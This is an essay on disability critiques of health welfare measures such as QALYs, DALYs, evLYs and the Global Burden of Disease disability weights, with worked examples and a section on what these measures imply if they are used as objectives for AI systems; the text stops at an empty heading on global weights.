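# Disability critiques of welfare metrics and what they imply for AI objectives

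## How health and wellbeing measures put a number on disability

Health economists and governments often have to compare treatments with very different benefits. One drug may add months to the life of a person with cancer, while another relieves migraine without extending life. To put both on one scale, economists give every state of health a number, including ordinary life with a disability. Disability scholars and advocates object that the numbers are too low, that they come from the wrong people, or that they count the effects of barriers, such as a missing ramp, as effects of the impairment. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could also use these numbers, because a developer who wants a system to improve people's lives needs some quantity for it to increase, and health economists already have several.

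### QALYs and DALYs

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life multiplied by a quality weight. A weight of 1 stands for full health, and 0 is equivalent to being dead. When a person's health changes over time, the periods add up:

QALYs = (weight 1 × years 1) + (weight 2 × years 2) + …

Suppose a woman will live four years at a weight of 0.7 and then six years at 0.5. Her total is 2.8 + 3.0 = 5.8 QALYs. A treatment that raises the second weight to 0.6 brings the total to 6.4, a gain of 0.6. If the treatment costs £18,000 more than her present care, each extra QALY costs £30,000. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, compares that cost with a threshold. Since April 2026 the standard threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, according to NICE's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026*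 (2026), so this treatment would fall within it.

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) counts losses. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, and the total for a disease has two parts:

DALYs = (deaths × remaining life expectancy) + (cases × disability weight × years with the condition)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition equivalent to death. Suppose a disease kills one person who could have expected to live 25 more years, and leaves ten others with a condition weighted at 0.2 for eight years each. The death contributes 25 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) and the condition contributes 10 × 0.2 × 8 = 16, for a total of 41.

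Planners try to gain QALYs and avert DALYs. The two scales run in opposite directions, so a disability weight of 0.2 roughly corresponds to a quality weight of 0.8, but researchers have derived the weights differently. QALY weights usually come from a sample of the public, whereas the DALY approach took its values from medical experts, as *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes. Those experts answered a person trade-off question about how many people with one condition would match a number of healthy people. A newer unit, the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY), doesn't use ratings of conditions, since it counts points of life satisfaction that people report for themselves.

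### Where a quality weight comes from

Most of the dispute concerns the weight. NICE prefers to obtain it from the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on which patients rate their own mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five answers for each, from no problems to extreme problems. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), an announcement from the professional society for health economics, explains that the answers form a five-digit profile, where 11111 is full health and 55555 is the worst state the questionnaire can describe. There are 3,125 possible profiles.

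Economists convert a profile, which describes a patient's health state, into a quality weight using a value set, a table that lists a weight for every profile. The calculation starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem. The size of each subtraction comes from choices made by members of the public, who therefore determine how bad the state a patient reports is.

The usual way to elicit those choices is the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a health state and offers a choice between living in it for, say, ten years and living for a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If x years in full health are as good as t years in the state, the state's weight is x/t, so a respondent who settles on seven healthy years instead of ten gives it a weight of 0.7.

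Some respondents would rather die at once than live ten years in the state. For them, no positive number of healthy years is equivalent to those ten years, so interviewers add ten healthy years before the state begins. The respondent then compares x healthy years with ten healthy years followed by ten in the state. If the two seem equal, the state's weight is (x − 10)/10, which is negative whenever x is below ten. A respondent who settles on four healthy years would give up six healthy years to avoid ten in the state, which gives the state a weight of −0.6.

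The newest British weights come from this method. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, 1,102 of them by video call. Each person valued ten of the study's 102 health states. Rowen and colleagues dropped the answers that participants said they would reconsider, then used a regression model to estimate weights for the states that nobody valued. The worst state has a weight of −0.567, so a QALY calculation counts a year in that state as worse than not living that year.

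The set replaces one from the 1990s, built for an older questionnaire with three answers per item. Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, set the two side by side:

| | Old UK set (EQ-5D-3L) | New UK set (EQ-5D-5L) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 243 | 3,125 |
| Lowest weight | −0.594 | −0.567 |
| Average across states | 0.137 | 0.322 |
| Median across states | 0.109 | 0.336 |

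The two ends of the scale have hardly moved, but most health states in between now score higher. NICE's public question-and-answer page, *The EQ-5D-5L*, attributes this partly to people being less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, and partly to changes in the questionnaire and methods. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, reports that the ranking of different aspects of health has also changed, with anxiety and usual activities counting for more than before, mobility and self-care for less, and pain still for the most.

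Higher weights benefit some disabled people and disadvantage others. Suppose the old set of weights put a condition at 0.4 and its treated form at 0.7, and the new set puts them at 0.55 and 0.75. An extra year of life with the untreated condition now counts for 0.55 QALYs instead of 0.4, but a year of successful treatment gains only 0.2 instead of 0.3. Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they re-ran 39 past NICE decisions with the new weights. For the 17 cancer decisions, where longer life is typically the main benefit, the QALY gains rose by 12.5% on average. For the 11 decisions on treatments that improve life without lengthening it, the gains fell by 37.5%, and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%.

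In its equality assessment, *Modular update* (2026), NICE concedes that the new weights are likely to have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on disabled people whose treatments do not affect how long they live. It names multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and hearing loss among the conditions that might be affected. NICE went ahead on the grounds that the new weights reflect what the public now cares about and come from better methods. It confirmed the adoption on 27 August 2026, according to Lamb (2026), *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a commentary for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. So a change in the answers of 1,200 people, most of whom were imagining the health states they were asked about, can alter which treatments disabled patients get.

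### Forecasts, experience and the case for public weights

Healthy people who value a profile with severe mobility problems have to predict what living with those problems would be like, and their predictions often differ from the reports of people who have lived with them for years. Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life where outsiders expect a poor one, a finding known as the disability paradox. Lundberg, a disabled public health researcher, warns in the critique *Disability and Health State Utility Values* that the gap varies between populations and areas of life, so a single correction would not fix every weight.

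There are reasons to doubt the forecasts whatever the size of the gap. In *A new method for valuing health*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out that respondents have very little time to imagine, from abstract descriptions, states they have probably never been in, and that some consider only a few of the five items. They think people form their preferences during the interview, which is why the wording of the task matters so much. When they tried a slower method that gave 76 people in England time to reflect, almost a quarter said that no EQ-5D state was worse than being dead. The pilot was small and used a simplified questionnaire, but there must still be a good deal of disagreement behind a negative average like −0.567.

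Most agencies nevertheless use the public's weights. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literature in *Whom should we ask?* and found 82 articles with arguments on one side or the other. A good part of the case for the public is about fairness. Taxpayers or insurance payers fund the care, so their values should guide how the money is spent. Patients have a vested interest, and may underrate their own state if a low rating makes their treatment look more effective. A common standard matters too. NICE prefers a single questionnaire for consistency between evaluations, according to its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), and requires that the weights behind such questionnaires come from a representative sample of the UK population.

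The most careful version of the argument comes from the Washington Panel, a group of American experts whose 1996 recommendations shaped the field. The panel appealed to a veil of ignorance, a philosophical device in which people choose rules before knowing their own place under them. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation for a health state classification system* quotes the panel as saying that the public should decide while "blind to its own self-interest". As with buying insurance, before anyone knows who will fall ill, everyone has a stake in spending the common fund where it does the most good, and nobody has a reason to favour one disease.

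The argument is a good one for letting the public decide how to share money, but a much weaker one for letting the public estimate what a disability is like. A sensible buyer of insurance would ask people who have been through each outcome how bad it is. The panel itself wanted weights from "fully informed members of the community", and a short interview about unfamiliar states does not meet that condition. OHE also points out that respondents in a time trade-off consider their own health, and that people may answer differently when they consider how a health system should share its resources. If the public has authority because it pays, it would be natural to ask people about those priorities, which interviewers do not do.

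The guidelines of Sweden's agency for medicines and dental care have long favoured weights from people who are in the condition over an average from people who have had it described to them. Helgesson and colleagues found that the main argument for this policy is that patients know the condition better. They also found that both sides cite adaptation. Supporters of patients' weights argue that healthy people fail to foresee how well they would adjust, while supporters of public weights object that patients have already adjusted. Which side is right depends on whether a life that seems good to someone who has adjusted to the condition really is good, and no survey can settle that.

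### Three views of disability

An older disagreement about the nature of disability underlies the choice of respondents. On the medical model, disability is a deficiency or abnormality in the individual, and the proper response is to cure or reduce it. A quality weight fits this model easily because it is attached to the person's state, and the difference between the weight and 1 is the amount that medicine could in principle restore. The model clearly makes sense for a condition such as migraine, which would be painful in any society. Lundberg objects that researchers treat the model as a neutral starting point, when it is one view among several and reflects particular Western values.

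The social model of disability distinguishes a person's impairment, such as legs that do not bear weight, from the disadvantage created by stairs, employers and bus designs. Lundberg observes that current methods do not separate these two sources of harm. A wheelchair user who reports severe problems with usual activities may have those problems because their workplace has no lift, but the weight will still count them as poor health. A planner who sees a health deficit then looks to spend on treatment, when a lift might have done more. The social model also has limits, since better buildings do not remove fatigue or pain, and Lundberg accepts that impairment sometimes lowers quality of life and can warrant medical help.

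On the mere-difference view, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, being disabled does not by itself make a person worse off, though it may do so in an unaccommodating society. Its defenders can grant that a deaf person misses music and that this is a real loss. They argue that every kind of life misses some goods and that a disability can bring others, so the loss of one good does not show that the life as a whole goes worse. Critics reply that it would then be acceptable to cause a disability in someone who has none. Defenders usually answer that forcing a large change on a person is wrong in any case, and that becoming disabled can be very hard even if being disabled is not. If the view is correct, disability alone never justifies a lower rating of someone's wellbeing, though pain or discrimination still could. Lundberg cites two works as evidence that many disabled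 people would choose to stay disabled, but one is a survey of disabled activists, so it is poor evidence about disabled people in general.

### Four recurring objections

Disability critics return to the same four complaints about these measures, and each of them would survive a satisfactory answer to the others.

Defenders of using public samples to set the weights say that these samples include disabled people. Lundberg replies that a minority cannot shape an average in which it remains the minority. For the new British set, NICE's patient representatives advised on the study's design and interpretation, which is different from answering the survey. A more direct test is to have disabled people and the general population value the same states. Bray, Edwards and Schneider set out to do this in *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D*, comparing the preferences of people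 with impaired mobility with those of the general population for a questionnaire designed around such impairments.

The weight might measure health, wellbeing, or the fit between a body and its surroundings, and the EQ-5D mixes them. The clearest case is its mobility item, where the answers concern walking and leave out other ways of getting about. Bray, Spencer and Edwards (2020), in *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment*, calculated the effect under the old British set of weights. The worst answer for mobility was "confined to bed", which took 0.664 off the score. Someone who could not walk but got around well by wheelchair, and who ticked that box for want of a better one, could score no more than 0.336 even with no other problem. A wheelchair user who ticked the middle answer would have scored far higher. The weight could therefore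 depend on how a person read a question that did not fit, and Bray and colleagues expect the five-answer version to have the same fault because it is still about walking.

A third complaint is that QALYs are added up without regard to who receives them. If one patient's weight after treatment is 1 and another's is 0.6 because of a lasting disability, ten extra years count as ten QALYs for the first and six for the second, so a planner who wants the largest total will prefer the first. This would happen even if the weights were perfectly accurate. Agencies can soften the effect, as NICE does by multiplying the gains from treatments for the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. In effect, NICE accepts that the plain sum is not always the right guide.

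The last objection is that the measure's five items on functioning and symptoms leave out friendships, respect, and the company of other disabled people, which Lundberg says may improve a disabled person's life. Family carers are mostly left out too. A 2024 review by Kanters and colleagues, which NICE cites, found that only 4% of NICE's standard appraisals up to 2022 had included carers' quality of life. Economists can answer that a health measure is supposed to measure health, and that other budgets and tools deal with the rest. That answer is fair if people use the number only for health spending, but it fails if they treat the number as a measure of how well a life is going.

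### From a measure to an AI objective

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its developers train it, or its users instruct it, to maximise. Training repeatedly adjusts the system to raise its score on the objective, while a user might tell it to divide a hospital budget so as to produce the most healthy life years. Anyone who wants such a system to benefit people must define benefit in a form that a machine can calculate. QALYs, DALYs and WELLBYs are attractive because they reduce very different outcomes to one number, have years of data behind them, and are endorsed by governments and health agencies. But those agencies seldom follow the number alone. A NICE committee can accept evidence from another questionnaire when the EQ-5D suits a condition badly, and can be flexible about the threshold when a treatment reduces health inequalities. A system that simply maximises QALYs has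 no such discretion unless its designers build it in, and it would apply the wheelchair user's 0.336 in every decision where that figure affected the total.

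## One treatment, two patients: does extending a disabled person's life count for less?

Suppose a hospital has one liver and two patients who will each die within days without a transplant. With it, each would live ten more years in the condition they were in before their liver failed. One was in full health, and the other has paraplegia, which has a weight of 0.8 in a value set. Saving the first produces 10 QALYs and saving the second produces 8, so a planner who maximises QALYs must choose the first. The legal scholar Govind Persad uses these figures in *Considering Quality of Life while Repudiating Disability Injustice* (2019). The planner would let the second patient die because of their paraplegia, even though it is unrelated to the liver failure and the liver would work equally well in both patients.

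If a health state has a negative weight, extending a patient's life in that state counts as a loss. Under the new British value set, ten more years in the worst state count as −5.67 QALYs, so a planner who maximized total QALYs would withhold a liver from a patient in that state even if nobody else needed it. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects that the loss reflects only the general public's ratings, since patients in such states usually consider their lives well worth living.

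### Double jeopardy

The best-known name for the objection is double jeopardy, which the British philosopher Harris gave it in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). A person first suffers an accident or illness that lowers their quality of life. When they later need life-saving treatment, that lower quality of life counts against them, so the first misfortune leads to a second and worse one.

Harris argues that QALYs appeal to us because most people would prefer a shorter, healthier life to a longer one in severe discomfort. He thinks this preference is a good reason to give a patient whichever treatment offers them more QALYs. But a woman who would choose one healthy year over three uncomfortable ones for herself hasn't agreed that doctors should let her die, when she could live three more years in discomfort, to give a stranger one healthy year. Harris therefore accepts QALYs for choosing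 between treatments for the same patient and rejects them for choosing between patients.

Harris instead offers the principle that "each life counts for one", so he would save as many lives as possible, whatever their length. He imagines six patients who would each gain one year and a seventh, George, who would gain seven. George's operation costs five times as much as each of the others. Maximising QALYs would mean treating George, because his operation gives seven years for five units of money, while treating the other six gives six years for six units. Harris would treat the six. That verdict has some appeal, but the principle is harder to accept when one patient would gain a month and another would gain forty years. Harris allows that a few hours or days may not be worth having, though he leaves that judgement to the patient.

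Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in 1995, in an exchange laid out in *QALYs and the original position*, a set of notes for a Pomona College philosophy course. They first point out that QALYs often favour people in poor health, because someone with a low quality-of-life weight has more room to improve and can gain more from a treatment that raises quality of life than someone who is nearly well. They concede that life-saving treatment is different, and defend the QALY there with the veil of ignorance, which the Washington Panel also used to defend public weights. They argue that people who did not know which patient they were would want the treatment to go wherever it most served the interests of the person saved.

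The course notes include a calculation missing from the original reply. In the liver example, a person behind the veil has an even chance of being either patient. If the hospital maximises QALYs, their expected gain is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 QALYs. If it tosses a coin, they have a one-in-four chance of being the non-disabled patient and getting the liver, and the same chance of being the disabled patient and getting it. Their expected gain is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 4.5 QALYs, half a QALY less than under maximisation.

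Harris answered that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, so a person behind the veil has no reason to rank one patient's survival above the other's. He also doubted the method, because people behind a veil might choose something unjust, such as slavery. Singer and his co-authors replied in *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance* that potential improvements in the length and quality of life should decide who gets resources.

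The veil calculation shows what follows from a lower weight, but it cannot settle whether the weight should be lower, because the figure of 8 is one of its inputs. If people with paraplegia value their next ten years as much as anyone else does, both entries are 10, and maximising and tossing a coin give the same expected 5.

### Shorter lives and lower weights

The two liver patients had the same ten years ahead of them, but some disabilities also shorten life. These disabilities lower a QALY total through both fewer years and a lower weight on each year. Nielsen (2025) separates the two effects with an example in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*. A health service can afford to treat only one of two groups of ten people. Group A contains one disabled person and group B contains five. Treatment gives each non-disabled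 patient 20 more years at a weight of 1, and each disabled patient 15 more years at 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained by non-disabled patients | 9 × 20 = 180 | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Years gained by disabled patients | 1 × 15 = 15 | 5 × 15 = 75 |
| Total years | 195 | 175 |
| Total QALYs | 180 + 12 = 192 | 100 + 60 = 160 |

Group A leads by 32 QALYs. Without the quality weights, it would still lead by 20 years, so by this count shorter life expectancy accounts for 20 of the 32 and the lower weight for the other 12. The split depends on which factor is removed first. If both groups lived 20 years and the weight stayed in place, group A would lead by 16 QALYs, so each factor would account for 16. Either way, correcting the weights would remove only part of the disadvantage.

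Nielsen, a Danish philosopher, calls the effect of lifespan quantitative discrimination and the effect of the weight qualitative discrimination. He thinks the quantitative kind is easier to justify, and cites surveys in which the public seems to agree. The difference is hard to explain, though. The American philosopher Frances Kamm argues that if a life at 0.5 is the only one a person can have, they may reasonably do as much to keep it as they would to keep a life at 1. That is a good reason to ignore the weight. But a person whose only option is five years may want them as much as they would want ten, so Kamm's argument would rule out counting years as well.

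Kamm's second argument appeals to equal respect. A disability is part of what someone's life is like while they live it, whereas any sort of person might live a longer or shorter time, so preferring the longer life doesn't mean preferring one sort of person. Nielsen replies that this doesn't explain why disability, out of all the traits that affect what a life is like, shouldn't be counted, unless we already assume that counting it is disrespectful.

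Nielsen's own argument is about what an outsider has the standing to judge. If two children are equally keen to play the piano, and one could use it for ten years and the other for one, a parent can fairly give it to the first without any view about which of them plays better. In the same way, a planner can see that more years serve anyone's interest in living, but has no authority to say that a disability makes that interest weaker. This seems right for blindness or paraplegia. It is much less convincing for an irreversible coma, which Persad counts as bad under any arrangement of society because it leaves no room for experience. Lifespan is also less neutral than the piano example suggests, because where disabled people die early from worse care, a planner who counts only years will give them lower priority as a result. Nielsen's claim is modest, though, and he allows that both kinds of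 discrimination may be unjustified.

Another philosopher, Greg Bognar, rejects the whole objection. As Nielsen reports his view, critics have shown only that cost-effectiveness could be used to discriminate, and have wrongly concluded that agencies do use it that way. Agencies generally use averages to compare treatments for the same condition, then offer whatever passes the threshold to every patient with that condition; NICE committees don't choose which of two patients gets a liver.

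Bognar is right about the routine, but the weights can still harm disabled patients within it. Suppose a drug costs £30,000 for each year of life it adds. For patients in full health, that is £30,000 per QALY, which is within NICE's range. For patients whose condition has a weight of 0.6, it is £50,000 per QALY, and NICE would normally reject it. Nielsen adds that the principle of maximising health would discriminate even if every agency applied it gently. This matters for anyone who intends to give an AI that principle alone as its objective.

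### The trap between saving and curing

The obvious remedy is to give a disabled person's year a weight of 1. John, Millum and Wasserman (2017), in *Healthcare Allocation Without Disability Discrimination*, supply figures that show the difficulty. If paraplegia has a weight of 0.55, a year of life with paraplegia is worth 0.55 QALYs, and curing it for a year is worth the remaining 0.45. For any weight w, the two values are:

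Saving a disabled person for a year = w

Curing the disability for a year = 1 − w

The value of saving a disabled person's life, w, and the value of curing the disability always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. When w reaches 1, saving a person with paraplegia counts for as much as saving anyone else, but surgery that would let a newly injured woman walk again counts for nothing. A planner would then choose to treat someone's unstable ankle over providing that surgery. Persad quotes the ethicist Paul Menzel, who calls this the "QALY Trap". A defender of the mere-difference view might accept the result for some lifelong disabilities, but hardly anyone would accept it for a recent spinal injury.

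The value of a saved year with paraplegia and the value of a year of cured paraplegia have to add up to 1 only because a single number determines both. A planner could instead use two numbers, counting every saved year as 1 and a year of cured paraplegia still as 0.45. That avoids the trap as stated, but it creates a different problem when one treatment affects both the length and the quality of life.

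Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, show this with two healthy 20-year-olds, Alice and Beth, who have caught a fatal disease. The clinic can treat only one of them, in one of three ways:

- X gives Alice 45 years, blind.
- Y gives Beth 60 years, blind.
- Z gives Beth 35 years in full health.

After careful thought, Beth strongly prefers Z to Y. It seems right to choose Y over X, because Y gives the same kind of life for 15 years longer. It also seems right to choose Z over Y, because Beth wants it and Alice loses nothing. But the only reason to choose Z over X is Beth's sight, and Alice would live ten years longer, so anyone who refuses to discriminate must choose X. These preferences are circular. Someone who holds them would pay a little to swap X for Y, Y for Z, and Z for X, and end up with the original treatment and less money.

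One possible solution is to give priority to whoever could gain the most years and let that person choose which treatment to receive. Beth gets priority because Y would give her the most years, but she chooses Z. Beckstead and Ord then imagine that, just as the doctor is about to inject her, the vial for Y breaks, though nobody was going to use it. Beth can no longer gain the most years, so the doctor must treat Alice instead. Lotteries don't help, because the same circle reappears in the chances that each treatment deserves.

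Beckstead and Ord conclude that any system must prefer a smaller benefit, override a patient's own choice for no gain, discriminate against disabled people, or accept circular preferences. They think the last two are the easiest to accept, and that QALYs compare fairly well with the alternatives. With blindness weighted at 0.5, QALYs total 22.5 for X, 30 for Y and 35 for Z, which is at least a consistent order. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how much each fault matters. Few clinics will face a case like Alice and Beth's, and an agency that seldom has to rank such options might reasonably accept a rare inconsistency to avoid discounting disabled lives every day.

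### How the disability comes to be a disadvantage

Persad looks for a way out in the causes of the lower weight. His pathways approach sorts the disadvantages that come with a disability by how they arise:

| Source of the disadvantage | Example | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's private preferences | Reluctance to date someone with a certain condition | No |
| Injustice towards disabled people | Illegal discrimination by employers | No |
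| Nature | Severe pain, coma | Yes |
| A fair compromise between competing needs | A website layout that suits blind users but slows people who navigate with switches | Yes |

The first row is modelled on *Palmore v. Sidoti*, a 1984 custody case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that neighbours' possible prejudice against a stepfather's race did not justify moving a child. The prejudice was real and might have hurt her, but the court would not give it legal effect. Persad argues that a health system should likewise refuse to let a person's chance of getting a liver depend on how badly other people treat them.

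If half the loss in the liver case comes from bias and unjust policy, the planner adds half of the missing 0.2 back to each year, and ten years with paraplegia count as 9 instead of 8. The non-disabled patient still gets the liver. The two patients would be level only if the whole loss were social, so the result depends on how much of the loss is social, which no value set records. Persad wants planners to decide this using testimony from disabled people and advice from experts on how disadvantage arises. He leaves open which theory of justice they should use, so two honest committees could easily disagree about paraplegia.

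Persad's approach makes the trap less severe by ignoring socially caused losses only where doing so helps disabled people. This appears to let a planner value the saved year at 0.9 and still credit a cure with the full 0.2, so the two values no longer have to add up to 1.

### Equal-value life years and the alternatives

The best-known attempt to put two numbers into a formula is the equal value of life years (evLY). The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses the prices of drugs, introduced it in 2018. Its appeal in the United States is partly legal, because a drug-pricing statute quoted in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* forbids Medicare to treat extending a disabled person's life "as of lower value". The calculation splits a treatment's benefit at the point where the patient would otherwise have died:

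evLYs gained = (years the patient would have lived anyway × gain in quality weight) + (added years × 0.851)

The evLY calculation weights every added year at 0.851, the average quality weight of American adults, whatever the patient's condition. Suppose a patient on usual care would live seven years at a weight of 0.5, and a new drug gives nine years at 0.7. Under both measures, the drug gains 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 over the first seven years. The two added years count as 2 × 0.851 ≈ 1.7 evLYs, but 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 QALYs. The drug's total gain is therefore 3.1 evLYs, compared with 2.8 QALYs.

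In 32 comparisons that ICER reported between 2019 and 2021, the evLY gain was on average 16% higher than the QALY gain. In about a third of them, the two gains were identical because the treatment did not lengthen life. Using the evLY instead of the QALY therefore does not change the measured benefit of a treatment that only improves a disabled person's quality of life.

An older idea, from the Norwegian economist Erik Nord and colleagues in 1999, counted each added year as 1. Health years in total, a more recent measure from Anirban Basu and colleagues, also counts each added year as 1, and then counts gains in quality separately over the whole of the longer life, including the added years. Healthcare Economist, a blog, sets the formulas side by side. For the liver patients, with each person's earlier condition as the baseline, the measures give these results:

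| Benefit | QALYs | evLYs | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten added years in full health | 10 | 8.51 | 10 |
| Ten added years with paraplegia | 8 | 8.51 | 10 |
| Ten added years, and the paraplegia cured | 10 | 8.51 | 12 |
| Paraplegia cured for ten years the patient would have lived anyway | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The evLY scores the two original patients equally and still counts the benefit of curing someone who was not dying. In the third row, though, the cure adds nothing to the score, so the trap remains, but only for the added years.

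That weakness shows most clearly with two drugs for the same patient. Suppose she would live five years at 0.6 on usual care. Both drugs add two years without changing those five. She would spend the added years at 0.8 on the first drug and, because of side effects, at 0.4 on the second. Any patient would want the first. It scores higher on QALYs gained (1.6 against 0.8) and on health years in total (2.4 against 1.6), but the evLY gives both drugs 1.7. PIPC's *Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)*, a briefing from an American patient advocacy group, objects that in added years "quality-of-life gains do not count". The evLY also ranks the treatment Beth does not want above the one she does, because it scores her 60 blind years at 51 and her 35 healthy ones at 30.

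Health years in total passes the two-drug test, but adding a third treatment can change the order of the first two, because the period over which quality counts depends on which treatments are compared. Mike Paulden and colleagues demonstrate this in *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total* (2024), and advise decision-makers to avoid both this measure and the evLY. The evLY's ranking of two treatments can depend on which one is standard care. For example, one treatment might give 20 years at a quality of 0.9, or 18 QALYs, and another 22.4 years at 0.8, or 17.92 QALYs. If the first is standard care, the second scores 20 × 0.8 + 2.4 × 0.851 = 18.04 evLYs and ranks higher. If the second is standard care, the first adds no years, so the evLY calculation uses QALYs and the first ranks higher, by 18 to 17.92.

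Basu states his reply to Paulden in his paper's title, *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*. He has a point, since people's convictions about Alice and Beth are inconsistent, and any measure that respected all of them would be inconsistent too. ICER's answer is to treat both cost per evLY and cost per QALY as primary results, and its current rules (ICER, 2025) require analysts to explain any large difference between them. Cost per QALY would show the difference between the two drugs above that cost per evLY misses.

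NICE already applies severity weighting, which leaves the QALY itself unchanged. *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* (Pan, Skroumpelos and colleagues, 2026), a review by drug-company staff and consultants, describes the two tests for the extra weight. Absolute shortfall is the number of future QALYs that people with the condition stand to lose, and proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of their expected QALYs. These weights favour treatments for severe illness, including many that disabled people need, but they don't help the patient with paraplegia who is waiting for a liver. If both patients are the same age and will die within days without a transplant, each stands to lose nearly all the QALYs NICE would expect at that age, so each qualifies for the top multiplier of 1.7. The non-disabled patient's score becomes 17, still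 higher than the 13.6 for the patient with paraplegia.

John, Millum and Wasserman propose also considering how the patient's life has gone so far. As Persad describes their proposal, a disability lowers a patient's priority because saving them does less good, and raises it because they have already had a worse life. The two effects will often roughly cancel out. But a man who has lived happily with paraplegia for thirty years would get the extra priority only on the assumption that those years went badly, which he may well deny. Someone who became paraplegic last month would get almost no extra priority, because they have had so little time to be worse off.

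## The Global Burden of Disease and its disability weights

Comparing blindness with back pain worldwide requires one set of weights that applies everywhere. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, has supplied one since the 1990s. It reports the losses in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Its founders also meant the unit to show how much good health programmes do, according to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a guide to the calculations. Blindness had a disability weight of 0.60 in the version that the World Health Organization (WHO) used for 2004, but only 0.195 in the 2010 version. The weight fell because the researchers had asked different people a different question.

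### Trading lives against lives, and lives against cures

A panel of ten health experts set the weights that the study published in 1996, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. They used a method called the person trade-off, in which each panellist imagined having enough money for only one of two programmes. One would give 1,000 healthy people an extra year of life. The other would give an extra year to n people who all had a certain condition. Whoever missed out would die that day. The panellist looked for the n that made the two programmes equally good, and the weight followed from it:

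disability weight = 1 − 1,000/n

Someone who settled on 2,000 therefore gave the condition a weight of 0.5. The old weight for blindness likewise implied that extending the lives of 2,500 blind people was worth as much as extending those of 1,000 sighted people.

The panellists also answered a question about cures. How many people would a programme have to cure of the condition to do as much good as giving 1,000 healthy people another year? If the answer is m, and each cure restores the weight's worth of health for a year, then:

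disability weight = 1,000/m

A panellist who thinks a blind person's life matters as much as anyone else's would answer 1,000 to the life-extension question, which gives blindness a weight of 0. She might also think that curing 4,000 blind people would do as much good as extending 1,000 lives, which gives it a weight of 0.25. Both opinions are reasonable, and plenty of people hold both. But the organisers required the two weights to match, so she would have to change an answer. She could raise her first answer to 1,333, which rates blind people's lives lower, or she could decide that no number of cures would do as much good as extending 1,000 lives. This is the QALY Trap again, except that the panellists had to resolve it themselves before their answers were recorded.

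The Geneva panel worked through 22 conditions in detail and placed several hundred others by comparison with those. *Disability Weights*, an online post about the method, reports that nine other groups of experts repeated the exercise and that their average was close to Geneva's. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of experts, but it doesn't answer the objection that the procedure itself pushed people towards certain answers, because a shared procedure would push every group the same way.

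### The dispute over the panels

Arnesen and Nord (1999) made that objection in *The value of DALY life* after taking part in the procedure at a training workshop for European researchers in Rotterdam in May 1998. Colin Killick, a disabled student at Harvard, recounts their report in *Mistaking the Map for the Territory*. When a participant answered 1,000 to the life-extension question, the organisers called the answer unreasonable, because it implied "that there is no need to spend resources on disabled people", and suggested a higher number. Arnesen and Nord polled 11 other participants, and six felt that the organisers had led them towards particular answers.

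The Dutch organisers, Essink-Bot and colleagues, replied to the journal, accepting that the two questions were different and need not give the same value. But they denied that a disability weight makes a disabled person's year worth less. They argued that it compares how severe conditions are, and that without it nobody could show any benefit from preventing or curing a disability, which would be the real discrimination. They also complained that the workshop had 20 participants and that nobody had polled the organisers. Arnesen and Nord answered that the people running a session could hardly report how it felt to be a participant.

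The survey of eleven people is very small, but the main argument doesn't depend on it. Essink-Bot and colleagues give a fair account of the cure question, where a positive weight only means that a cure does some good. The formula for the life-extension question, however, gives a positive weight only if more than 1,000 disabled people must live another year to match 1,000 healthy people living another year. A panellist therefore could not call a condition severe without also saying that a year of life for 1,000 people who have it is worth less than a year for 1,000 healthy people.

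Christopher Murray, the measure's main architect, and his colleague Acharya had already defended the result in 1997, writing that people in different groups consistently preferred, "after appropriate deliberation", to extend healthy lives. If people were told during that deliberation that equal treatment was unreasonable, their stated preference is weak evidence of what they believe. Killick also reports Murray's view that the weights should reflect how valuable society judges it to avert a disease, not what people with the disease think of it. That resembles the case for using the public's QALY weights, but these weights came from a panel of ten health professionals, who were not a sample of any society.

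The descriptions of the conditions were also a problem. Hilda Bastian, a consumer advocate who took part in a later session, called the session an "Alice in Wonderland" experience. According to Killick, every condition on her list, including pregnancy, lasted ten years, and none, including cancer, was fatal. Bastian concluded that the participants were valuing states that nobody is ever in.

### One weight for every country

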